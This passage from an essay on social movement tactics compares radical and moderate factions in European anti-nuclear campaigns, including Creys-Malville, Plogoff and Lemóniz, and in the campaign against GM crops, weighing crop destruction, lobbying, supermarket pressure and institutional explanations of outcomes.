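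In the longer run, German moderates gained more than those anywhere else. The Green Party, which grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement, entered the federal parliament in 1983 and the federal government in 1998. The government announced a phase-out in 2000, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) estimates that protest raised the probability of the closures between 2011 and 2023 by 10 to 30 percentage points.

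### France: a death and a cancellation

In 1974 the French government announced the Messmer Plan, which envisaged 170 reactors by 2000 to meet all the country's electricity needs. *From Resistance to Co-Management?* (Topçu, 2022) traces how officials dealt with the opposition, drawing on 51 interviews, archives and years of attending activists' meetings. By 1976 the opposition was one of the largest anti-nuclear movements in Europe. Its moderates included the Association of Scientists for Information on Nuclear Energy (GSIEN, from its French initials), which researchers and trade unionists set up in 1975. GSIEN checked official reports and publicised what they left out. In 1976 it warned that a major accident at Superphénix, a fast-breeder reactor planned for Creys-Malville, could claim a million victims.

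On 31 July 1977, tens of thousands of people marched on the reactor site at Creys-Malville. Most were peaceful, but some had come prepared to fight their way in. Police fired grenades, one of which killed Vital Michalon, a young physics teacher, and several people lost a hand or a foot. The company went on building the reactor. Activists and historians have often dated the movement's decline from that day. If they are right, repression and fear reduced turnout for the whole movement.

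Koopmans and Duyvendak's evidence puts the decline later. In a 1978 survey, a year after the death, French people who found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable still outnumbered those who found it worthwhile by two percentage points. In the same period, French protest reached levels that no other European anti-nuclear movement matched. Protest collapsed after 1981, when the Socialists came to power and continued the nuclear programme. The survey has no earlier reading, so opinion may have fallen from a higher level after Creys-Malville, but the movement survived.

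Hope of a Socialist victory had sustained French activists in the late 1970s, according to Koopmans and Duyvendak. François Mitterrand's party had promised a moratorium on the Messmer Plan. Once in office, it cancelled the reactors planned for Plogoff, at the western tip of Brittany, but went on building elsewhere. Plogoff's residents had resisted the project, many of them by throwing stones at riot police during a public inquiry in 1980. Their resistance was at least as stubborn as the protest at Creys-Malville, but it was local and came a year before an election that the opposition could win.

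Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, counts Plogoff as a local victory that barely changed the national programme. The government trimmed the programme slightly, but Kolb attributes this to a forecast surplus of electricity, which must also have made Plogoff easier to give up. The government gave way at the site with the most determined opposition, but the scientists in GSIEN, who wanted to change the whole programme, got no moratorium.

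Superphénix eventually closed. A left-wing coalition that included the Green Party made the decision in 1997, twenty years after Michalon's death. Technical faults had kept the reactor out of service for much of its life, so many people outside the movement could accept the Greens' demand to close it.

### What the French experts gained

GSIEN and its successors did gain access, so France is a useful test of whether access leads to concessions. Topçu found that in the 1970s the state electricity company and the atomic energy commission considered scientific critics the most dangerous, because they could not be dismissed as ignorant. Both institutions mostly refused to debate GSIEN in public.

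This changed after 1981. The new government gave some of the scientists and trade unionists senior posts in a new energy agency and in ministers' offices, and it let local opponents join information commissions near the plants. Many of these commissions stopped working within a few years, and the rest relied heavily on the plants' operators for information. After Chernobyl, when French authorities played down the radioactive fallout, citizens set up two laboratories to measure radiation. The laboratories took no position on nuclear power, and calls for a national phase-out almost ceased.

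In the late 1990s officials invited the independent laboratories and GSIEN to help investigate whether the reprocessing plant at La Hague had caused childhood leukaemia nearby, but left out Angry Mothers, a local protest group. The investigation could neither establish nor rule out a link because nobody had kept adequate health records, and officials later admitted they had known it would be inconclusive. Topçu judges that the experts' participation served mainly to calm the controversy. One of the laboratories refused to join a similar committee on old uranium mines. A local group that did join soon resigned, saying that the official nuclear safety institute controlled it.

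French officials praised scientific criticism as responsible, partly to make other opponents look irresponsible. This is the contrast mechanism from the government's point of view. The moderates' standing rose, but support for their cause did not. The government had also found a way to reward moderates that required little of it and, like Rath's offer at Seabrook, did not affect the reactors.

Topçu concludes that expert activism is most effective alongside oppositional protest and even radical criticism. If all the critics argue in terms of radiation measurements, officials can confine the debate to how to manage the risk. People who reject nuclear power altogether keep open the question of whether to use it at all. And when scientists and radicals cooperate in public, the government finds it harder to praise one group at the other's expense. Haines's explanation of the civil rights movement's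 funding depends on donors seeing the difference between factions, while Topçu's depends on the factions staying different but refusing to disown each other.

The evidence for this conclusion is mostly that experts working largely alone won few concessions. Topçu also observes that institutions welcome scientific critics most readily once a technology is in place. By the time the independent laboratories appeared, reactors supplied nearly 70 percent of French electricity, and a radical movement might have done no better. The combination she recommends has not yet clearly succeeded against French reactors either. From 2016 young activists occupied land around the planned nuclear waste store at Bure, in eastern France, and refused to take part in official consultations, and the state excluded and repressed them. A similar occupation did help to stop an airport near Nantes. The French record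 is therefore good evidence that access to institutions does not guarantee influence over them, but weaker evidence that radicals supply the missing influence.

### Lemóniz

Spain had the most violent radical flank. The electricity company Iberduero began building two reactors at Lemóniz, on the Basque coast near Bilbao, in the early 1970s. The moderate opponents, who included residents' associations, local committees and a commission for a non-nuclear Basque coast, could bring well over 100,000 people into the streets of Bilbao. The radicals were ETA, the armed group fighting for Basque independence, which took up the issue and attacked the plant and its staff.

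ETA's bombs killed two workers at Lemóniz in 1978 and another in 1979. In January 1981 it kidnapped the chief engineer, José María Ryan, demanded that Iberduero demolish the plant, and murdered him a week later. In May 1982 it murdered his successor, Ángel Pascual. Work stopped, and Iberduero never resumed it. The Socialist government elected that autumn included Lemóniz in a moratorium on new reactors, which took effect in 1984.

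The moratorium might have stopped Lemóniz anyway. It also halted two reactors at Valdecaballeros, in the south-west, and one at Trillo, east of Madrid, and ETA had no such campaign at either site. Electricity demand had grown more slowly than planners expected, and the companies were deep in debt. But the government allowed companies to finish reactors that were already well advanced, and the first one at Lemóniz was nearly complete. So the killings probably did stop at least that reactor.

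ETA stopped the plant by terrorising its workers, which would have been just as effective if no one had marched in Bilbao. Iberduero did not turn to the peaceful opponents as a reasonable alternative to ETA, so the attacks did not have a positive radical flank effect. The moderates got the outcome they had campaigned for but had no influence over it, and they lost control of their cause. Ryan's murder led to a general strike and large demonstrations against ETA in the Basque Country, and afterwards anyone who marched against Lemóniz had to explain that they did not support his killers.

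Peaceful opponents also faced danger from the state. In June 1979 a civil guard shot dead Gladys del Estal, a young demonstrator, at an anti-nuclear gathering in Tudela, in neighbouring Navarre. Spain had only just become a democracy, and the police might have behaved this way without ETA, but ETA's campaign gave them a reason to see Basque protesters as a threat. The campaign therefore damaged the peaceful opponents' standing and perhaps their safety, even though the technology they opposed was defeated.

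### Institutions and tactics

Tactics differed widely across these four histories, but Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, argues that a country's institutions explain more of the results. He asks how open a political system is to new demands, for example through parties, parliaments and hearings, and how strong the state is at carrying out its policies. Sweden was open and strong, the United States open and weak, France closed and strong, and West Germany closed and weak.

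Opponents lobby, sue and stand for election in open political systems, where these methods have some prospect of success, and turn to confrontation in closed ones. The state's strength then affects whether they can block anything. American opponents could delay reactors through regulators and courts, and German ones could use courts and state governments that disagreed with Bonn, whereas the French government could ignore its opponents. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* likewise argues that French protest was as intense as protest elsewhere, but that courts, parties and local governments gave it no way to influence policy. *Political Frames and Legal Activity* finds considerable numbers of anti-nuclear lawsuits in France as well as in West Germany and the United States, so litigation alone does not explain the difference.

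If Kitschelt is right, comparing countries with and without a radical flank is misleading. A closed government provokes confrontation and refuses concessions, so radicals will appear where movements lose, even if they don't cause the losses. Similarly, a lawful movement in an open country may win because of that openness rather than its own lawfulness.

Kitschelt compared only four countries. Kolb tested his argument on 18 rich democracies, measuring success by the share of each country's intended reactors that opponents prevented before Chernobyl. Across all 18, the openness of institutions had no significant relationship with success. In Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, the movement prevented the country's first reactor although institutions were fairly closed. Among the other 14 countries, openness did matter. Kolb argues that a government that has already spent heavily on reactors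 will not change its mind, so opponents can only obstruct it, which requires courts, referendums or regional governments they can use.

The size and strength of the movement had no significant effect in either test. The best predictor was conflict among politicians, especially between the major parties, and public opinion also mattered. Spain and the Netherlands were exceptions, where movements succeeded despite rather closed institutions. Kolb does not single out ETA, but Lemóniz was one of the Spanish plants that companies planned but never finished, so ETA's murders may explain some of Spain's apparent success.

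Kolb's measure involves judgement, because he had to decide which missing reactors protest had prevented and which had failed for technical or economic reasons. With only 18 countries and several causes that tend to occur together, the statistics cannot separate the effects of those causes well. The movement's strength may also have mattered indirectly, by splitting politicians. The tests are most useful against the simple claim that a bigger or angrier movement wins more.

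Kolb predicts that disruption will win concessions only when politicians are divided and fear losing voters. Otherwise the government can ignore or repress the protesters. Plogoff fits this prediction, since the Socialists opposed the conservative government and an election was near. So does Creys-Malville, where a government in no immediate danger kept building. Politicians were also divided in West Germany in 1986, and protest there continued until Wackersdorf closed. These are only a few cases, picked after the event, but they suggest that whether a clash wins concessions depends on the political situation at the time.

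Others think these accounts give institutions too much weight. Jasper (1990), in *Nuclear Politics*, notes that French, Swedish and American policies were very similar during the 1973–74 oil crisis and then diverged, although the institutions had not changed. Jasper therefore also looks at what nuclear power meant to the people in charge, their careers, and how much freedom they had to act on their convictions. A country where enthusiasts for the technology ran the electricity company would build reactors that accountants elsewhere would cancel. For this reason, Jasper doubts that anti-nuclear protest caused much of the reduction in nuclear programmes. Rucht (1990), in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, compares the United States, France and West Germany and finds the idea of an opportunity structure too simple to explain the variety of groups and tactics.

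The sociologist Christian Joppke, who compared the American and West German movements, put more weight on how each state and its opponents came to see one another. American opponents could use hearings and lawsuits, and their movement became a collection of pragmatic groups arguing about safety and cost. The West German state offered fewer such channels and sent in the police, so many activists came to see the reactors as symbols of an authoritarian state. Their anger produced the militants at Brokdorf, but it also helped to produce the Green Party, which took it into parliament. Clamshell, with its occupations and consensus meetings, fits Joppke's American pattern poorly until about 1980, when what remained of it turned to electricity rates and legislation.

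### Costs, accidents and public opinion

Countries with little protest offer a partial check on the rival causes, and Britain is the clearest case. Koopmans and Duyvendak report that by 1988 Britain had reached only 44 percent of the nuclear share it had planned in 1974, though its anti-nuclear movement was very weak. The delays came mostly from problems inside the industry. A nuclear programme can therefore shrink a great deal without either radicals or effective moderates, and some of the reduction elsewhere would surely have happened without them too.

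In the United States, financial trouble and Three Mile Island affected nearly every company that was building reactors. NH Radical History credits the movement with making the public alert enough for the accident to turn Wall Street and Congress against the industry. That may be right, but companies had already cancelled orders before 1979 because of high interest rates and slower growth in demand, which Piazza and Perretti's study of cancellations left out. The effects of protest and cost are also hard to separate, since a lawsuit or licensing fight adds years of interest to a project's cost. This favours the moderates' methods, because hearings and lawsuits cause delay more reliably than a weekend protest at a plant's fence.

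Chernobyl was a similar shock for many countries at once, so comparing them helps to show what an accident does where no movement is ready to use it. Koopmans and Duyvendak counted protests in one national newspaper in each of four countries. Anti-nuclear protest rose sharply in West Germany, where the Wackersdorf campaign was already under way. It rose slightly in France and more in Switzerland, where a few mass demonstrations followed. In the Netherlands it did not change, and the few rallies drew only dozens of people. Yet the Dutch government, which faced an election within weeks, immediately postponed its plans for new reactors, which suggests that an alarmed government can concede without a radical flank.

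The next table gives Koopmans and Duyvendak's figures on plans and public opinion. The lead is the percentage who found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable minus the percentage who found it worthwhile, so a minus sign means supporters were ahead. The Swiss leads come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.

| Country | Nuclear share of electricity planned in 1974 (%) | Share reached in 1988 (%) | Opponents' lead, 1978 | Opponents' lead, 1987 |
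|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 68 | 70 | 2 | −3 |
| Belgium | 50 | 66 | 12 | 6 |
| West Germany | 47 | 34 | 11 | 19 |
| Switzerland | 44 | 37 | −2 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 43 | 19 | −32 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 43 | 5 | 26 | 27 |
| Italy | 43 | 0 | −24 | 46 |
| Denmark | 23 | 0 | −3 | 49 |

Public opinion in 1978 did not predict what happened to the reactors. Opponents were ahead in the polls in Belgium and France but lost, and were behind in Italy and Denmark but won. Koopmans and Duyvendak infer that the movements' success or failure shaped opinion. Where governments built the reactors despite opposition, people came to accept them, and where programmes stalled, people took this as proof that something was wrong with the technology. If so, a movement may persuade more people by winning one cancellation than by arguing.

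The inference is weaker for Italy. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987, after Chernobyl, and the closures followed the vote, so opinion clearly came first. Kolb also criticises the use of forecasts from the early 1970s, because several countries enlarged their programmes after the oil crisis. By those forecasts France slightly exceeded its plan, yet it built only about a third of the 170 reactors in the Messmer Plan. The ranking of countries looks more reliable than the percentages.

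Koopmans and Duyvendak also found the most protest where opponents had partly succeeded. Between 1975 and 1989, participation per million inhabitants was 26,000 in West Germany and 24,000 in Switzerland, compared with 15,000 in the Netherlands, where the movement had won its easiest battles early, and 9,000 in France, where it had mostly lost. Piazza and Perretti similarly found that American protests increased after cancellations. A small concession meant to end a campaign, as Albrecht's at Gorleben may have been, can prolong it.

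### Victories that did not last

Governments have since reversed or begun to reconsider some of the largest concessions the movement won. Belgium's parliament repealed its 2003 phase-out law in May 2025. In the same year the Italian cabinet approved a bill to allow reactors again, the Swiss government proposed lifting its ban on new ones, and the Danish government, whose parliament had ruled out nuclear power in 1985, began to study modern reactors. Sweden had dropped its phase-out well before. These shifts came more from concern about the climate and, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, about gas supplies than from any change in the anti-nuclear groups.

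Nobody has revived the cancelled plants at Wyhl, Plogoff or Lemóniz. A parliament can repeal a phase-out with one vote, but a company that wants to return to an abandoned site has to raise the money, apply for a new licence and face local opposition again.

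## The movement against genetically modified crops

While opponents of nuclear power usually fought plants that companies had already begun to build, opponents of GM crops in Europe faced a technology that had barely arrived. Within about three years, supermarkets had taken GM ingredients out of their food and governments had stopped approving new crops. European farmers still grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, and Harrison puts Europe's share of the world's GM crops at about 0.05 percent.

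The movement had a large moderate faction of environmental, consumer and farming groups that lobbied governments and shops, and a radical flank that uprooted test crops, mainly in Britain and France. We know the dates of the main events, so we can check which concessions came after the radicals became visible.

### From mad cow disease to a moratorium

In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating beef from cattle with "mad cow disease". Later that year the first shipments of American GM soya reached Europe, and in November the French newspaper Libération ran the headline "Beware of mad soya". Kuntz (2014) adds in *The GMO case in France* that French politicians were already frightened by a scandal over HIV-contaminated blood, for which three former ministers later stood trial. Kuntz is a plant biologist who strongly defends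 GM research and regards most of the French government's later decisions as cowardice.

European public opinion turned against GM food quickly. Between 1996 and 1999, the share of survey respondents opposed to it rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 33 to 51 percent in Britain and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece. Press coverage became more frequent and more hostile in the same years. Some of the events that triggered this shift, such as mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, had nothing to do with GM crops.

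In December 1996 the European Commission approved Bt-176, a maize that produces its own insecticide. Austria and Luxembourg banned it within months. In February 1997 the French prime minister, Alain Juppé, refused to let farmers grow it, although France had recommended it to the Commission. The chairman of the French expert committee resigned the next day. A left-wing coalition that included the Greens took office that summer. It allowed the maize but suspended GM rapeseed and beet.

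In June 1999 France and Greece, backed by Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg, formed a minority large enough to block any new approval of GM crops in the European Union, creating a de facto moratorium.

The best date for the end of the moratorium is May 2004, when the Commission approved its first GM product since the halt began, a sweetcorn imported for food. Some accounts give 2002 or 2003, when stricter rules on releasing and labelling GM products took effect. Approvals of crops for European farmers to grow have barely resumed. According to *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops*, the EU has authorised only a maize and a potato for cultivation since 1998, and the potato is no longer on the market.

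| Date | Confrontational acts | Concessions and court rulings |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 to early 1997 | Activists secretly damage small British trials | Austria, Luxembourg and France refuse Bt-176 maize |
| June 1997 | First destruction of a French trial | |
| November 1997 | | France allows the maize but suspends rapeseed and beet |
| March 1998 | | The British supermarket chain Iceland drops GM ingredients |
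| Spring to autumn 1998 | Destruction of a Norfolk beet field and a protest camp there; 40 British sites damaged by the end of the year | France's highest administrative court suspends Bt-176 after an appeal by Greenpeace |
| Spring 1999 | British destruction continues | Other large supermarkets and food manufacturers drop GM ingredients |
| June 1999 | French activists destroy public rice and rapeseed experiments | Seven governments begin the moratorium |
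| July 1999 | Greenpeace cuts down GM maize at Lyng, Norfolk | |
| September 2000 | | A jury acquits the Greenpeace activists |
| 2001 | French activists destroy several trials in August | The EU adopts stricter rules on releasing GM organisms |

A radical flank cannot have caused the earliest concessions, because most outsiders had not yet noticed the radicals. Juppé's refusal came four months before anyone destroyed a French trial. In Britain, newspapers hardly reported the first attacks, and few people knew about them except readers of activist newsletters. Iceland acted before the Norfolk destruction brought the tactic to national attention.

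The supermarket decisions of 1999 and the moratorium followed a year of well-publicised crop destruction, so radicals could have contributed to them. But comparisons between countries suggest that any contribution was limited. Doherty and Hayes (2012) found in *Tactics, Traditions, and Opportunities* that sabotage of GM crops was concentrated in Britain and France. Britain was not one of the seven countries whose governments blocked approvals, and six of those seven had no comparable campaign of destruction. Opposition also rose much more in Greece than in Britain or France. In Austria, more than 1.2 million people signed a petition against GM crops in April 1997.

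This evidence is not conclusive. Greeks and Austrians could read about the British and French protests, and France, which had a radical flank, helped lead the blocking group. Surveys from only two years also cannot show whether opinion moved before or after particular protests.

### Why the supermarkets gave way

Researchers have mostly studied how governments respond to protest. Schurman argues in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* that the structure of the industry was a primary reason the European movement succeeded. In *Targeting capital*, Schurman and Munro (2009) test this kind of explanation by comparing Britain, where the movement effectively closed the market for GM food, with the United States, where its impact was negligible.

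A GM crop passes along a commodity chain from seed company to farmer, grain trader, food manufacturer, supermarket and shopper. A British shopper who disliked Monsanto, the American company that led the industry, could not boycott it, because it sold seeds to farmers. But farmers would buy the seeds only if everyone further along the chain accepted the harvest. The movement could therefore hurt Monsanto by frightening companies that had no particular attachment to GM crops.

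British supermarkets were vulnerable to pressure over GM food. A few large chains sold most of the country's groceries, many under their own names, so a scare about one ingredient could make shoppers distrust the whole store. GM soya had no benefit that shoppers could see, so a chain gave up little by removing it. Friends of the Earth leafleted customers and briefed the press, and once the supermarket Iceland had dropped GM ingredients, any chain that still used them stood out. The rivalry resembles the game-theoretic model of Baron and colleagues, in which firms outbid each other to avoid being the one attacked.

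American food companies competed more on price and convenience, and farmers had already planted GM maize and soya on a large scale. *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (Schurman and Munro, 2006) traces the movement's origins to the United States some thirty years earlier, when the technology was new. The younger movement succeeded where the older American one failed, which counts against explanations that rely on the activists' experience.

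Industry leaders may also have misread their opponents. FoodAnthropology's *Fighting for the Future of Food*, a review of a book by Schurman and Munro, describes the two camps as living in separate cultural worlds, each offended by the other's reasoning. Executives thought they were benefiting the world as well as their shareholders. Harrison notes that Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign but still lost the market.

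Schurman and Munro's explanation does not depend on a radical flank, because a retailer that fears for its brand is worried about its customers whether or not activists sabotage crops. Sabotage may have made customers more worried by keeping GM food in the news, but this effect is hard to separate from those of mad cow disease and the leaflets.

The retailers' decision also outlasted the moratorium. The EU has approved more than 60 GM crop varieties for import as food or animal feed, according to *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*, yet shops in most member states still sell almost no food labelled as GM. However, European farmers feed their livestock large amounts of imported GM soya, and the meat carries no GM label.

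The United States also had a much more violent flank, which won nothing. On New Year's Eve 1999 the Earth Liberation Front, a clandestine group, set fire to offices at Michigan State University that housed a programme on GM crops for poor countries, causing about $1 million of damage. No supermarket chain or regulator changed its policy in response, and in 2009 a court sentenced one of the arsonists to almost 22 years in prison. Biofortified's *GMO crops vandalized in Oregon* (2013) reports that sabotage of GM crops had nearly ceased in the United States for a decade, apart from attacks on papaya trees in 2011 and 2012. American protesters faced an industry that had little to fear from shoppers, and the fire did not change that.

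### Britain: night-time gardening and a public trial

British activists usually destroyed GM crops at night and left without being identified. They came largely from the young, anarchist-leaning groups that had fought road building earlier in the decade. Doherty and Hayes report that activists damaged 40 sites by the end of 1998 and another 70 in 1999. Courts in England and Wales convicted crop destroyers in only two cases, and the penalties were small fines. Chenoweth and Schock found far harsher repression wherever a movement had an armed flank.

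Another group, genetiX snowball, pulled up plants openly and invited arrest. It wanted thousands of people to do the same, and about 1,000 pledged to take part, but few did. Companies obtained court injunctions against the first participants. Members of the radical network Earth First! accused the group of "spectacular lobbying" because it asked only for a five-year moratorium and a government review. The EU did halt approvals for almost exactly five years, though many lawful groups had wanted a halt too.

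Greenpeace had been organising environmentalists, organic farmers and consumer groups to lobby against GM crops since earlier in the 1990s. In July 1999 it sent 28 people to cut down a GM maize trial at Lyng. They included its executive director, Peter Melchett, who was also a farmer and a member of the House of Lords. The action received more public attention than any other crop destruction in Britain. The activists argued that they were stopping GM pollen from contaminating other crops. They went free in September 2000 after two court trials.

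Melchett's part in the action makes it difficult to sort the British groups into radicals and moderates. Greenpeace, one of the largest moderate organisations, had used the radicals' tactic and did not seem to suffer for it. The verdict is weak evidence about public opinion, since it came from one jury, but it suggests that ordinary people could hear all the details of the destruction and still sympathise with those responsible. The action caused more trouble inside the movement. GenetiX snowball had planned to use the same site and complained that Greenpeace had not consulted it. Some of Greenpeace's national branches thought the action had compromised the organisation's commitment to nonviolence.

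The Labour government, which at first supported GM crops wholeheartedly, decided to test them on a larger scale before allowing farmers to grow them commercially. The industry agreed to wait. These farm-scale trials ran until 2003, and activists claimed to have damaged 91 of the 476 sites.

The trial results helped the movement. Scientists reported in October 2003 that fields of GM beet and rapeseed contained fewer weeds and insects than conventional fields, which would leave less food for birds. The reverse was true of maize. The government then refused to support GM beet and rapeseed, basing its decision on the trials that activists had been trying to destroy. If activists had ruined many more sites, the government would have had less evidence for refusing.

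In March 2004 the government said it would allow Bayer, the German chemical company, to sell its GM maize. Bayer withdrew the maize that month, saying the conditions attached to the approval had made it uneconomic. Doherty and Hayes point out that more than 50 protests had targeted Bayer in the preceding months. The conditions and the protests are both plausible reasons for the withdrawal. The protests may have made a marginal product less attractive, but British supermarkets also did not want GM food. No British farmer has grown a GM crop commercially.

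### France: the voluntary reapers

French activists destroyed crops in daylight and gave the police their names. In 2003 they formed the *Faucheurs volontaires*, or voluntary reapers, a national campaign that about 7,000 people joined. Members signed a charter of nonviolence and could use only their hands and feet to destroy plants. José Bové, a sheep farmer and a leader of the small left-wing farmers' union Confédération paysanne, was the campaign's best-known figure.

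The reapers wanted to be tried in court, and they used the hearings to argue that the law was unjust. They cited Charles de Gaulle and other French leaders who had once disobeyed the state. They raised money together to pay the fines. A former campaign director of the union told Doherty and Hayes that the prosecutions had forced the organisations involved to agree on a common justification. Clamshell, by contrast, never settled its argument about cutting fences. The courts were sometimes lenient. When 58 people stood trial for uprooting Monsanto maize at Poinville in 2007, the first court discharged them, though an appeal court later convicted them.

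Acting openly exposed activists to prosecution. Bové served two prison terms of about six weeks each, and others received fines or suspended sentences. Some activists objected to the approach itself. René Riesel, who had led the earliest French actions with Bové, broke with him because Riesel rejected any strategy that relied on the state to regulate the technology.

France is a poor test of the radical flank effect because Greenpeace France and other large groups belonged to the same coalition as the reapers, and Bové spoke for both the lobbying and the crop destruction. Outsiders could not easily compare a respectable faction with an extreme one. The French case is better evidence of whether destruction works than of whether it helps moderates who stand apart from it.

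Destruction did not deter farmers. The reapers destroyed about half of all field trials each summer between 2004 and 2007, but commercial planting of MON810, Monsanto's insect-resistant maize, rose from about 490 hectares in 2005 to 5,000 in 2006 and 21,200 in 2007. Activists attacked some of these fields and grain stores too. With no French buyers, farmers sold the harvest to animal breeders in Spain, and planting continued until the government ended it.

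Nicolas Sarkozy was the only candidate in France's 2007 presidential election who did not declare himself against GM crops. After winning, he wanted environmental groups to join a national consultation called the *Grenelle de l'environnement*. According to Kuntz, they negotiated an assurance that summer that he would ban GM cultivation. Monsanto was not invited to the consultation. The government then delayed the ban, and on 3 January 2008 Bové and 15 others began a hunger strike. Nine days into it, the government agreed to suspend MON810.

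France's concession on MON810 is the best candidate for a positive effect of confrontation in the movement against GM crops. Four summers of destruction of GM crops had put them at the top of the agricultural agenda, so a president who wanted environmentalists' approval knew what they would ask for. The hunger strike then made it embarrassing for the government to break its promise. But the government had made that promise to groups that could apply moderate pressure by refusing to attend its consultation. Most French people also opposed GM food by then, and the government gave up little, since MON810 covered only around 1 percent of France's maize and imports of GM animal feed continued.

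French and European courts ruled the ban unlawful in 2011, and the French court did so again in 2013. The European Food Safety Authority had rejected the scientific justification for the ban. Ministers renewed it each time, and parliament passed a law in 2014 to replace it. A year later the EU allowed member states to forbid GM cultivation for reasons other than safety, and many did.

Later in 2008, after the suspension, activists destroyed all five of Monsanto's remaining multi-year trials in France. They then began to attack crops bred by an older method, mutagenesis, calling them "hidden GMOs". Kuntz thinks concessions encouraged opponents to become more radical and demand more, which resembles what Piazza and Perretti found after reactor cancellations. Doherty and Hayes describe a partial shift in the other direction, since the Confédération paysanne also worked on amendments to the 2008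 law on GM crops, which one member said it would hardly have done two years before.

### How field trials became a public issue

GM crops have to be tested outdoors, because a plant that resists pests in a greenhouse may fail in a field or affect other plants. In the 1980s, French scientists treated the field trial as an ordinary step in an experiment, of interest mainly to other scientists. In *Disentrenching experiment*, Bonneuil, Joly and Marris describe how it came to be seen as "an intrusion in the social space" that researchers had to negotiate with the people living and farming around it. They explain the change by following how scientists, activists, officials and others competed in different arenas to define the problem.

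Moderate and radical methods both contributed. Activists campaigned to learn where the trials were, and in March 2001 a Paris court ordered the agriculture ministry to list the municipalities that hosted them. Kuntz complains that publishing the list without providing police protection made the trials easy to find and destroy. Here a lawful demand for openness helped the radicals. That August, after activists destroyed more trials, ministers condemned the attacks, but the environment minister also asked for a debate on outdoor trials, and the agriculture minister asked for extra precautions. A public debate on field trials followed in February 2002.

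The French public research institute INRA then tried to involve critics in an experiment. At Colmar, in Alsace, it planted GM vines designed to resist a virus and let a group that included opponents of GM crops supervise the work. A lone activist destroyed the vines in 2009, and 65 people uprooted the replanted ones in August 2010. *Interactive Technology Assessment and Beyond*, an account of the project, concludes that a small part of the public will always refuse to take part in such a dialogue. The critics in the group could not bind activists who had never joined it, and a company that settles with moderates faces the same difficulty. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted 54 of the activists because it found that officials had misjudged the experiment's risks. The heads of 12 research institutions and universities protested.

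### Who paid for the destruction

Much of the destroyed research belonged to universities and governments. *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010), published by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, reports that by July 2010 Kuntz had listed more than 70 acts of vandalism against academic or government GM research in Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland. Most of the experiments were field tests of the crops' safety. The list excludes attacks on company trials, so it cannot show what share of all attacks were on public research.

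In 2008, vandals destroyed all 400 or so potato plants in a University of Leeds trial. The researchers then abandoned the trial, one of them wrote in Times Higher Education's *Vandalism of GM crop puts British academic freedom under threat* (2008). In Germany, activists destroyed about half of the country's field trials in 2009. In July 2011, masked attackers used bats and pepper spray against guards at trials meant to improve safety assessment, according to ISAAA's *Field Trials Destroyed in Germany*. One German university said it gave up its trials because it could no longer cope with "massive opposition from politicians and the general public", a statement that the biotechnology magazine GEN (2008) quoted with contempt. Switzerland decided to set up a protected field site, expected to cost €600,000 a year.

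The attacks also turned many scientists against the movement. *Epistemic cultures and scientist's public commitment in the GMO controversy* (2006) found that most of the seven petitions that French scientists signed on GM crops after 1996 were responses to the destruction of trials. One, in September 2003, had about 1,400 signatures. The movement still had some scientific allies, but the destruction let its opponents defend research, which was easier than defending Monsanto's profits.

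In 2012, activists announced that they would "decontaminate" a trial at Rothamsted, an English research station, of wheat engineered to give off a chemical that aphids release as an alarm signal. The researchers publicly appealed to them not to destroy the work, thousands of people signed a petition in support, and police kept the protesters out. A member of the team writes in *How to eat an idea* that the threat was disturbing to live with. The extra security cost about £180,000. The wheat had repelled aphids in the laboratory but did not do so in the field, so the undisturbed trial produced the kind of evidence against a GM crop that opponents said they wanted.

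The movement drew the most criticism for opposing Golden Rice, which contains a substance the body turns into vitamin A. *Removing politics from innovations that improve food security* points out that academic and government breeders developed it in the public interest, though campaigners presented it as a company's attempt to control rice. In August 2013 protesters broke into a trial in the Philippines and uprooted the plants. Scientists around the world condemned them, and the trials continued elsewhere. The Philippine government approved the rice for cultivation in 2021. In 2024 a court revoked the permit after farmers' groups and Greenpeace sued, so the lawsuit did far more to stop the crop than the destruction had.

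### Did the destruction change policy?

Critics of the movement argue that these attacks mainly harmed public research, while supermarkets and national governments decided what happened to GM food. The timing of the first concessions and the comparison between countries support this reading fairly strongly. Big companies could move their research to other continents, but universities could not. *Genetic Modification for Agriculture* quotes Mark Lynas, who destroyed British trials in the 1990s and later apologised, as saying that the resulting regulation has made biotechnology "prohibitively expensive to all but the very biggest corporations". If so, activists who opposed corporate control of seeds helped to weaken the corporations' main competitors.

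Doherty and Hayes disagree, and think the British and French campaigns of direct action were successful "by any yardstick". They point to the costs the campaigns imposed and the attention they drew more than to public sympathy. A company must test a crop outdoors before it can sell it, so destroying half of the trials every year raises the cost and delays the product. Limagrain, a French seed company, warned in 2007 that it would stop its GM research in France if the destruction continued, and then moved its trials out of Europe. Curry (2013) similarly claims in *Seeds of Conflict* that activist raids kept Europe free of GM crops.

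The number of field trials notified to the EU fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* counts 1,687 notifications between 1991 and 2001 and 868 in the next 17 years, and attributes the decline partly to vandalism. But the moratorium would have had the same effect by itself, because companies have little reason to test crops they may not be allowed to sell. The steepest fall came in the years when approvals had stopped. The French evidence that vandalism mattered is better, because Limagrain gave the destruction as its reason for threatening to leave the country. But Limagrain had an interest in blaming vandals, and almost nobody in France would buy the product.

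Many of the movement's leaders said that safety was not the issue, although the charge that activists destroyed the evidence on safety assumes that it was. During the French debate of 2002, Greenpeace's Bruno Rebelle said that his organisation was not afraid of GM crops but objected to the kind of society they belonged to. The reapers objected to patents and industrial farming. For such people, a successful safety trial would only have brought the crop nearer to market. This defends them against the charge of irrationality, but not against the complaint that they ruined other people's work, including public research into crops that no company owned.

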